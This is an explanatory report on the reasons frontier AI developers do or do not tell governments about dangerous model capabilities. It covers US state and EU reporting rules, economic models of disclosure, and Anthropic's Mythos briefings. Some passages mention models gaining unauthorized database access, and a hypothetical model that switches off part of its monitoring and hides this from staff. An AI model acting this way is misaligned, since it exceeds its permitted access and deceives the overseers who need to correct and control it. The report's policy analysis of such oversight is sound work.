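# Why AI developers tell, or do not tell, governments about dangerous capabilities

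## What counts as notice of a dangerous capability, and when is it required?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The skills that make them useful to a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm. Some of these capabilities have already appeared outside the laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on California's AI law whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

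A developer gives notice of a dangerous capability when it tells a government body that a model has such a capability or may soon have it. The definition includes capabilities a model may soon have because a developer can often see one coming in an earlier or partly trained version. A published test report is not notice unless the company sends it to a government body, even though officials can read it. Handing over a model for testing is not enough by itself, because the company hasn't said what the model can do. An accident report may contain notice if it explains which of the model's abilities led to the accident.

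### How a developer comes to know

Much of what a developer knows about a model's dangerous capabilities comes from evaluations. Staff write tasks that stand in for the harm, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a test network, and compare the model's results with those of human experts or with a level set in advance. They may test a version of the model without its usual training to refuse, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, testers act as attackers and try whatever they think might get the model to do harm. Staff can also discover a capability by accident, since companies use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers.

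The developer knows first mainly because it alone has the model before release. Outsiders can test only what the company lets them test, and a proper test needs extensive access. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, lists what EU rules count as adequate access. This may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, and the recommended period is at least twenty business days before release. A government that has no agreement with the company has none of this access. It may also lack people who could use it because, as Ziosi observes, the companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

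Developers often have only inconclusive evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. The model may pass some tests and fail others, or do just well enough that staff cannot rule out that it would seriously help an attacker. There may then be no single day on which the company discovers the capability, which makes it hard to apply any law that counts a reporting deadline from discovery.

### Three routes to a government

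A government can learn of a dangerous capability because the company promised to report it, because a law requires the company to, or because its own testers examine the model.

If a developer promises to notify a government, it usually does so in its safety framework, the document that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels at which the company will add stronger protections, and the company may also promise to tell a government when a model reaches one. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and Kodama and Chen explain that its commitments, though voluntarily chosen, then bind the company, which can be fined for breaking them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds,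 mitigations, outside assessors and incident response. The list does not include telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold.

Joint testing lets officials see results for themselves, so they depend less on the company's account. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. However, officials learn only about the models they receive and the dangers they test for.

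### Reports that the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The laws share most of their structure. Each applies to developers of models trained with about 10^26 computing operations or more and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws rely on two definitions, including one of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To count, the risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or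 user, or committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Illinois uses the same definition. A model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge throughout does not obviously meet the cyberattack condition, whereas the EU rules cover cyber offense in general.

The other definition is that of a critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. All three states recognize four such events:

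- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

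Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it.

In the European Union, developers' duties come mainly from the AI Act and a Code of Practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Reports go to the European AI Office, and the deadline depends on the type of harm.

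| Rules | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has facts enough for a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
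| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| All three states, large developers only | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state office named above (in Illinois, the Agency) |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
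| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |

The state deadlines start at different points, which matters when a company is unsure whether it has an incident to report. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying a formal conclusion. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the theft is a reportable breach under the EU Code but not a weight-theft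 incident under the state laws.

Not all of these duties apply yet, though California's does. New York's begins on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. The Illinois date is less clear. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to date the core duties, including incident reports, from January 1, 2028. The act itself attaches that date to the framework and the audits, but its section on incidents has no starting date. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due by January 1, 2029,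 a year after the date the law firm appears to give. New York's first summary also comes a year after its duty begins, which is consistent with the firm's reading but does not settle the matter.

### A capability that has harmed nobody

These rules leave a lot to the developer. Suppose that on February 1, 2027, a large developer finds in its own tests that an unreleased model, which nobody outside the company has used, can guide a person with little training through the production of a biological weapon. The finding fits the definition of a catastrophic risk almost word for word, but no critical safety incident has occurred because there has been no harm and no deception. The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines therefore do not apply, and neither does the 24-hour deadline, which requires an existing incident. There is also no serious incident to report under the EU Code.

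The developer's next report to the state is the periodic summary, which could be three months away. In California the developer may set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state office must agree to the change. The summary covers risk from *internal use*, meaning the company's own use of the model. A biological capability is mainly dangerous in the hands of outsiders, so a developer could argue that the finding does not belong in the summary.

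A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Officials can read the report when everyone else can, on or shortly before the day the public gets the model. The developer need not publish a transparency report on a model it keeps for its own use.

Two EU duties come closer to requiring a capability report, since neither depends on an incident. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the notification may contain little more than the model's size. Signatories to the Code also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, due around the time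 the model goes on the European market. This report can give notice of a dangerous capability, but for the hypothetical biological finding of February 1, it would arrive only around the model's release.

The result is different if, in February, the same model switches off part of its monitoring while doing routine programming for the company and hides this from the staff, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the staff discover this on February 1, the company must report it to New York by February 4 and to California by February 16. The law thus requires a prompt report when a model deceives its developer in this way, but not when the developer finds that the model could help make a weapon.

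New York's legislators seem to have wanted more than incident reports. Their reasons for requiring the reports include the need to monitor advanced capabilities that may emerge and threaten the public, but only an incident triggers the requirement. California's reporting portal has the same limit. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, invites only reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use risk. A developer may still write to the office about a capability.

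There is a case for building the law this way. An injury or a theft happens on a particular date, but deciding that a model has a dangerous capability requires a judgment about test results, so legislators who want prompt capability reports must find someone to decide how capable is too capable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against fixing technical limits in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a developer to report when a model crosses a threshold the developer set for itself, because the developer would already have decided what counts as too capable.

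### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government once imposed roughly this kind of duty. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their red-team tests, even if no accident had occurred. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026).

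Its partial successor is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Trump had put off signing a broader version in May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), the order does not require licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. It sets up a form of joint testing in which security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected "trusted partners".

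The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. Two other features matter more to a developer's decision about notice. The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so a biological one could go unnoticed, and participation is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had completed the testing framework in August but had not released it, so the public could not check what participants must tell the government about their own findings.

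In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a stricter rule in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. The Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Under the bill, a report on the biological finding of February 1 would be due by February 8 if the finding met the department's threshold.

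No such federal law appears to be in force in December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with incident-reporting and audit duties for advanced developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was still proposing principles for a future law (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). All three state laws would let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one.

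### The developer's four courses

A developer with reason to suspect a dangerous capability therefore has four options, and in many cases the law does not require any particular one.

An AI company can give full notice of a dangerous capability by telling a government body which model is involved, what it can do, which tests showed this, how sure the staff are, who has access to the model, and what protections exist. It can give vague notice, for example by writing that a new model shows "increased capability in biology" and that the company has taken suitable precautions. This may be true, but an official couldn't use it to decide whether to act. The company can also stay silent until a release or an incident reveals the capability. Or it can avoid finding out, by not running a test, running it on a weaker version of the model, or stopping once the results begin to look bad. The company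 then has nothing definite to report, and its silence is harder to fault afterwards.

The choice affects the following payoffs:

- The chance that the capability does harm. Officials can warn likely targets or help to secure the model only if they know enough, so this depends on how specific the notice is as well as on whether the company sends one.
- The release date, and the company's control over its own model. Officials who receive full notice may ask for a delay or impose conditions. Silence puts that off.
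- What rivals and investors learn, since a precise description of a danger is also a description of how good the model is.
- Legal exposure. A notice creates a record of what the company knew and when. Silence may break a reporting duty or a published promise, and it looks worse after an accident.
- The company's standing with officials, whose help or goodwill it may want later. Silence puts this at risk only so far as the government has some other way of learning the fact.
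- The cost of testing, and what the company itself understands about its product. A developer that does not look saves money and time, but it also does not know which protections the model needs.

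## What does economic theory predict about a company holding bad news?

The laws leave a developer largely free to keep quiet about a dangerous capability that has harmed nobody. But a well-known result in economics, called unraveling, suggests that developers have good reason to speak anyway. People come to treat silence as a sign of the worst news, so nearly everyone with something better to report reports it.

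Two economists published versions of the result in 1981, both about sellers who know more than buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by saying nothing about a poor product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer, and noted that a firm facing its regulator is in the same position. Both papers assume verifiable disclosure, meaning that the seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any statement. The result does not cover cheap talk, which is statements that are free to make and that nobody can check.

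### Five developers

Suppose five developers have each tested a new model, and the models' risk levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is the safest. The government knows there is one model at each level but not which developer has which. Each developer wants the government's estimate of its model's risk to be as low as possible. It can show officials its test results or say nothing.

If all five say nothing, the government's best guess of each one's risk is the average, 3. The developer with the safest model can lower its estimate from 3 to 1 by showing its results. The average risk among the four still silent is then 3.5. The developer at 2 would rather have an estimate of 2 than 3.5, so it speaks too, and the average among the silent rises to 4. The developer at 3 then speaks, which raises the average to 4.5, and the developer at 4 follows. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, so the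 government can work out its risk.

The developer at 4 ends up worse off than if everyone had kept quiet, since the estimate for it was originally 3. It reports its bad news only because, once the safer developers have reported, silence would make it look even worse. If each developer can follow this reasoning to its end, the rounds don't have to happen in real time, and four of them speak on the first day.

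In this setting, a vague statement helps a company no more than silence does. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that might hold anything from no apples to 100. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a developer that tells the government its model's risk is "no higher than 4" should expect officials to assume it is 4. Milgrom calls this kind of inference extreme skepticism, and shows that a salesman facing such a buyer does best to disclose everything that bears on the buyer's decision.

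Milgrom also found an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He set it aside as unreasonable because a buyer has no reason to ignore precise information. But an understaffed agency might still ignore such information.

Grossman was partly interested in whether the law must force sellers to speak or only forbid them to lie. If unraveling works, forbidding lies is enough. For AI, this would mean that a government had to punish false test reports but would not need to require developers to report capabilities, so the gaps in the state laws would do little damage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that companies use only in-house. It argues that developers that describe those models and their safeguards can earn more trust than developers that reveal nothing, and that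 they have an incentive to reassure policymakers. How reliable that incentive is depends on the assumptions behind unraveling.

### What the argument needs

The argument needs four conditions to hold at once:

- disclosure is free;
- the recipient can check what the sender discloses;
- the recipient is sceptical about silence, and the sender expects this;
- the recipient knows that the sender has the information.

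If officials could not check claims, the developer at 5 and every other developer would say that its model was a 1, and officials would learn nothing from the claims. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for a patient to verify. Grossman's partial remedy for such cases is a warranty. A carmaker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but anyone can see whether a car breaks down, so the carmaker can offer a warranty, and reluctance to offer one suggests a bad car. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a promise to pay for any harm its model causes. That would be a weak guarantee against a catastrophe, because the damage could cost more than everything the company owns.

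Checking also takes time. Milgrom worked out that when a buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the salesman reports as many of the most favorable ones as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose an official has time to study five of a developer's forty test results. The developer will report the five most reassuring, and the official will rightly discount them but still cannot tell whether the other thirty-five are mediocre or alarming.

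The assumption about what the sender knows is stricter than it looks. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his main model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Probably few regulators, if any, can do this. Milgrom suggests that later work might assume the buyer doesn't know how many facts the salesman has.

### When speaking has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, a company discloses information only if doing so raises the recipient's estimate of the company's value by more than the cost. Smith explains in the Stanford teaching notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this cost may come from producing and verifying the information, or from the damage done when competitors learn it.

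Suppose that giving notice is as bad for each of the five developers as having its risk estimated three-quarters of a point higher. The developers at 1, 2 and 3 still give notice. The developer at 3 bears a total burden of 3.75 by doing so, which is less than the estimate of 4 it would get by staying silent with the developers at 4 and 5. The developer at 4 stays silent, because giving notice would bring its total to 4.75, while silence alongside the developer at 5 gives it an estimate of 4.5. The process stops there, with the two most dangerous models undisclosed.

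If a developer's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosure has a cost c in the same units, then developers with a risk above 1 − 2c stay silent. The riskiest fifth stay silent when c is 0.1, and all of them do when c is 0.5 or more.

In this example, a sceptical government correctly estimates that the two silent developers average 4.5, but it does not know which of them has the model at 5, or what that model can do. A correct average may be enough for an investor pricing a share, but an official deciding which laboratories to warn about a biological capability needs those details.

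Because the government is right on average, its five estimates average 3 with or without the disclosures. The three developers that paid the cost of disclosing therefore gained nothing for the industry as a whole. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Developers that do not yet know their own test results thus share an interest in a norm of silence, but the public does not, because it benefits when officials learn the specifics.

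*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports a later result by Verrecchia that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, so on this account developers will disclose less than they would if the tests were more precise.

Smith reports that the model is often criticized for treating the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the news. For an AI developer, that cost probably rises with the danger of the capability. Reporting that a model is slightly better at chemistry may bring only an acknowledgment, while reporting that it can guide a novice to a working weapon may delay its release.

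Making a disclosure easier to check can also make it riskier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of detail that a company might share with outside evaluators about its internal tests. At the minimal level, the company only makes assertions about its test runs, which is close to cheap talk. At the next level, it describes its methods and sample sizes and gives confidence intervals. At the fullest level, it hands over complete reports and transcripts of its red-teaming. Full transcripts would let evaluators confirm the results and spot misleading ones, but they might also contain hazardous information. The paper suggests that companies redact sensitive details that are not central to the findings, or restrict who sees the riskiest reports. Both measures would reduce the risk, although redaction would leave evaluators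 less able to check the results.

### When nobody can tell whether the company knows

The cost of disclosure cannot fully explain why companies stay silent. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines why managers withhold even facts whose disclosure would not affect their firm's future earnings. Dye argues that they can do this because outsiders are unsure whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

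Even when disclosure is free, full disclosure cannot last if the government is unable to tell whether a developer has tested its model. If every developer with test results disclosed them, the government would conclude that a silent developer had none and would assume its model was average. A developer with a worse-than-average model would then do better by staying silent and passing for one that had not tested.

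How many developers stay silent depends on how likely they are to know their model's risk. Suppose that risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows it with probability p, and otherwise knows no more than the government does. The developer wants the government's estimate of the risk to be low. If the government assigns an estimate of t to any silent developer, a developer that knows its model's risk gains by revealing it when it is below t and by staying silent when it is above t.

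The government, for its part, sees a mixture of silent developers. A share 1 − p of all developers are silent because they know nothing, and their average risk is 1/2. A further share p(1 − t) are silent because they know that their risk is above t, and their average risk is halfway between t and 1, or (1 + t)/2. The government's estimate is the average over the whole mixture:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

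The denominator simplifies to 1 − pt. Multiplying both sides by twice that amount gives

2t − 2pt² = 1 − pt²

and so

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0.

This equation has one solution between 0 and 1:

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and t is 2/3, so a third of informed developers stay silent. Out of 100 developers, 25 are uninformed and 25 know their risk is above 2/3 but hide it. The average risk is 1/2 for the uninformed and 5/6 for those hiding it, so the average for all 50 silent developers is 2/3, which matches the government's estimate. If p is 0.96, t rises to 5/6 and a sixth of informed developers stay silent.

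| Chance that a developer is informed (p) | Risk above which it stays silent (t) | Share of informed developers who stay silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.83 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

Developers withhold the worst test results. When p = 0.75, developers tell the government about every tested model with a risk below 2/3 and stay silent about the rest. The government estimates the risk of an undisclosed model at 2/3, even if the true risk is 1, so the developer of the most dangerous model gains the most from silence.

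Even when a government is nearly sure that a company has tested its model, the remaining doubt lets the company withhold some bad news. Raising p, the probability that a developer is informed, from 0.75 to 0.96 only halves the share of informed developers who stay silent. Reducing that share to 1 percent would take a p of about 0.9999.

Greater government suspicion would not help. Smith cites a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer. Applied here, it means that t is already the harshest estimate of silent developers that the facts could justify under any pattern of withholding. Higher stakes would not help either. If every model became ten times as dangerous, t would rise tenfold too, and the same third of informed developers would stay silent at p = 0.75. Dye's reasoning therefore gives no reason to expect companies to become more forthcoming as their models become more dangerous.

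*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Woon-Oh Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further and identifies a way in which withholding can come to light. If outsiders discover bad news independently and the company responds with figures showing that matters are not as bad as people fear, it reveals that it already had those figures. An AI company that answered an alarming leak with its own, milder test results would likewise reveal that it had withheld them.

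An AI developer runs many tests, and officials do not know how many, so it is too simple to say that the developer either knows its model's risk or does not. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes several economic models of this kind. In one, by Shin, the evidence consists of signals with two possible values, like passes and fails, and the sender can choose which ones to show. Unraveling fails in these models too, because a sender cannot prove that it has nothing more to show. If a developer hands over twelve reassuring results, officials cannot tell whether it ran only those twelve tests or ran thirty and withheld the rest.

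Smith adds that the uninformed group may include managers who have information but no credible way to convey it. Many developers will have this problem because their test results are too mixed to prove anything to an outsider. Their honest silence makes it harder for outsiders to identify companies that are hiding clearly bad results.

The wording of companies' promises also makes bad news easier to hide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind commitment that applies when a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. If the model also poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with the authorities. The review notes that the company decides what the information will contain. If the company says nothing, an official cannot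 tell whether no model has reached a threshold or one has and the company considers its safeguards sufficient.

Disclosure costs and doubt about what developers know keep more informed developers silent together than either does alone. With a cost of 0.1 and no doubt, a fifth stay silent. With p at 0.75 and no cost, a third do. With both, the threshold t falls to about 0.56 and 44 percent stay silent.

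### Evidence from experiments and markets

These models assume that recipients reason well about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver then chose an action. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

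Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about information they had not been shown, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

A lenient government has a similar effect on the five developers. Suppose officials assign an estimate of 3.5 to any developer that says nothing, and never revise it. The developers at 1, 2 and 3 speak, and those at 4 and 5 do not. The true average of the silent pair is 4.5, so the officials underestimate the danger by one point. With a disclosure cost, a rational government would also lack details about each silent developer, but its estimate would be right on average.

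Government officials have more time and more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory game, so they may behave differently. But the exception for repeated feedback offers little reassurance, because officials rarely learn the truth about a silent developer, and perhaps only after an accident, so they have few chances to find out that they were too trusting.

The best evidence for unraveling comes from American streetcar companies in the 1890s, which were not legally required to publish their earnings. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies what happened when a financial newspaper started a quarterly supplement that listed almost all of them. About 75 percent disclosed their earnings in the first issue, in March 1895, and nearly all did by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies that held out, the better ones tended to disclose first, so the average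 quality of those still silent fell steadily, much as the theory predicts.

To explain the slow start, Bourveau and colleagues suggest that companies differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Suppose each developer's risk lies between 0 and 1. A developer that thinks one step ahead expects the government to assume that a silent developer has average risk, so it speaks only if its own risk is below 1/2. A developer that thinks two steps ahead realizes that silent developers will then have an average risk of 3/4, so it speaks if its risk is below 3/4. Another step moves the cutoff to 7/8, and endless steps lead to full disclosure. In the model that Bourveau and colleagues estimate from the data, streetcar companies reasoned further ahead over successive issues.

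But the streetcar business was unusually well suited to unraveling. Investors could be sure that a company knew its own earnings. The newspaper's subscribers paid for the supplement. Local competitors could already see how busy the cars were, so disclosure told them little that was new. Companies also had one standard figure to report every quarter, which made a missing report easy to notice. AI developers have no such figure for dangerous capabilities, so their silence is harder to notice.

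Unraveling stopped partway in the American market for salad dressing. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared sales before and after a federal law required nutrition labels. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a label, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and Mathios found that the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to reveal it. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings, the new labels could not have lowered their opinion of them. Labels were cheap and credible, and makers could know the fat content of their dressings, so unraveling most likely stopped because shoppers were not sceptical enough about missing labels.

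One company's disclosure can also prompt others to disclose. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks followed when Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and how other waste-management firms followed when one announced a write-off. A plausible reason is that outsiders who hear bad news from one firm become more confident that similar firms have it too, which raises p for the whole industry. If one AI developer told a government that its newest model had crossed a biological threshold, officials would have reason to ask every rival with a similarly capable model whether it had found the same.

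Companies disclose some bad news that these models predict they would hide. Smith cites a 2020 estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure cannot account for how often managers issue gloomy earnings forecasts. The standard models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers also worry about lawsuits and their reputation for candor. The models therefore probably underestimate how much bad news AI developers will disclose where similar pressures are strong.

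The nearest thing to field evidence on AI concerns what companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) examined 13 companies and found that they disclose less about their models' risks than about their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested for risks before release and reported the results on release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Companies have a reason to publish good capability scores because they help sell a model.

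Some of the other nine may not have tested, some may have thought the results too sensitive to publish, and some may have reported them privately to a government, so it does not follow that they had the most dangerous models. An outsider who cannot tell these cases apart is in the same position as Dye's uncertain investors. But by the end of 2025, competition among developers had not produced anything like the streetcar companies' near-complete disclosure.

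### Which conditions fail for AI developers

- Disclosure is not free, since a full notice can delay a release, inform rivals or expose hazardous details.
- Officials can check only part of what they hear, and *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk.
- Scepticism is doubtful, because officials seldom find out what a silent developer was holding back.
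- Officials often do not know what a developer knows: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists results of internal evaluations among the facts that policymakers may lack, and *The Closing Window* warns that, without visibility into AI development, they might not even know that a dangerous model exists.

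## What does a developer gain by telling the government?

In the economic models, a developer that gives notice gains only a lower estimate of its model's risk. A real developer may also get help with the danger, goodwill and a say in future rules, and its leaders and staff may think that telling the government is right. Even modest benefits of this kind can change whether a developer gives notice. When disclosure had a cost, the developer at risk level 4 stayed silent because notice would have left it a quarter of a point worse off, so extra benefits worth half a point would have led it to give notice.

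### Help with the danger

If a company's model can break into the computers that run a power grid, the company can restrict the model. But it has no authority over the grid and may not know which hostile groups are looking for such a tool. A government can have its intelligence agencies try to find out, and it can warn the utilities or order them to act.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a reporting system to use these powers. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed from a cybersecurity practice in which people who find a software flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. In their system, a "finder" (the developer, a contracted tester, an outside researcher or a government evaluator) discovers a dangerous capability and reports it to a "coordinator", ideally a US government office. The coordinator sorts the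 reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

One of their hypothetical cases follows a single report:

1. Partway through training, a developer's tests show that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the government's work on such threats.
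4. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its deployment.
5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to look for flaws in several infrastructure sectors, so that the flaws can be patched. Policymakers also impose security requirements on AI developers.
6. A year later, a hostile country builds a model with similar abilities and attacks, but does little damage.

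Even in this favorable case, the developer's report leads to new rules for the developer. The case also requires a capability that is equally useful for attack and defense. A new pathogen has no quick patch, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest that officials could ask DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders better. Defenders also need time, so hostile groups must either not know the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it.

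When the proposal appeared, no US office had the coordinator's job, and a company that wanted to report voluntarily had little guidance on how to begin.

### The Mythos briefings

In spring 2026 Anthropic did something close to this without a coordinator. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Hill reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before releasing it outside the company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration and said "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

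On April 7 Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from the public. It gave about 50 industry partners access so they could strengthen their defenses, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that a misconfigured content system had already exposed internal documents about the model in late March.

Officials responded quickly. AI Central describes emergency meetings between senior officials and executives from technology companies and banks, and a new coalition of rival laboratories to share intelligence. California's state cybersecurity center issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), describing the model's abilities and limited release. In May, Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending their systems, and then briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee,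 according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

It is hard to know how much of this the early briefings caused, because the public launch would have alarmed officials anyway. The best evidence that cooperation helped came in June. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relays an Associated Press report about a test on highly sensitive government computers. Anthropic could not have searched those systems for flaws without the government's cooperation. Flaws still have to be patched once found, however, and in mid-April Cyber Daily reported that 99 percent of Mythos's discoveries were still unpatched.

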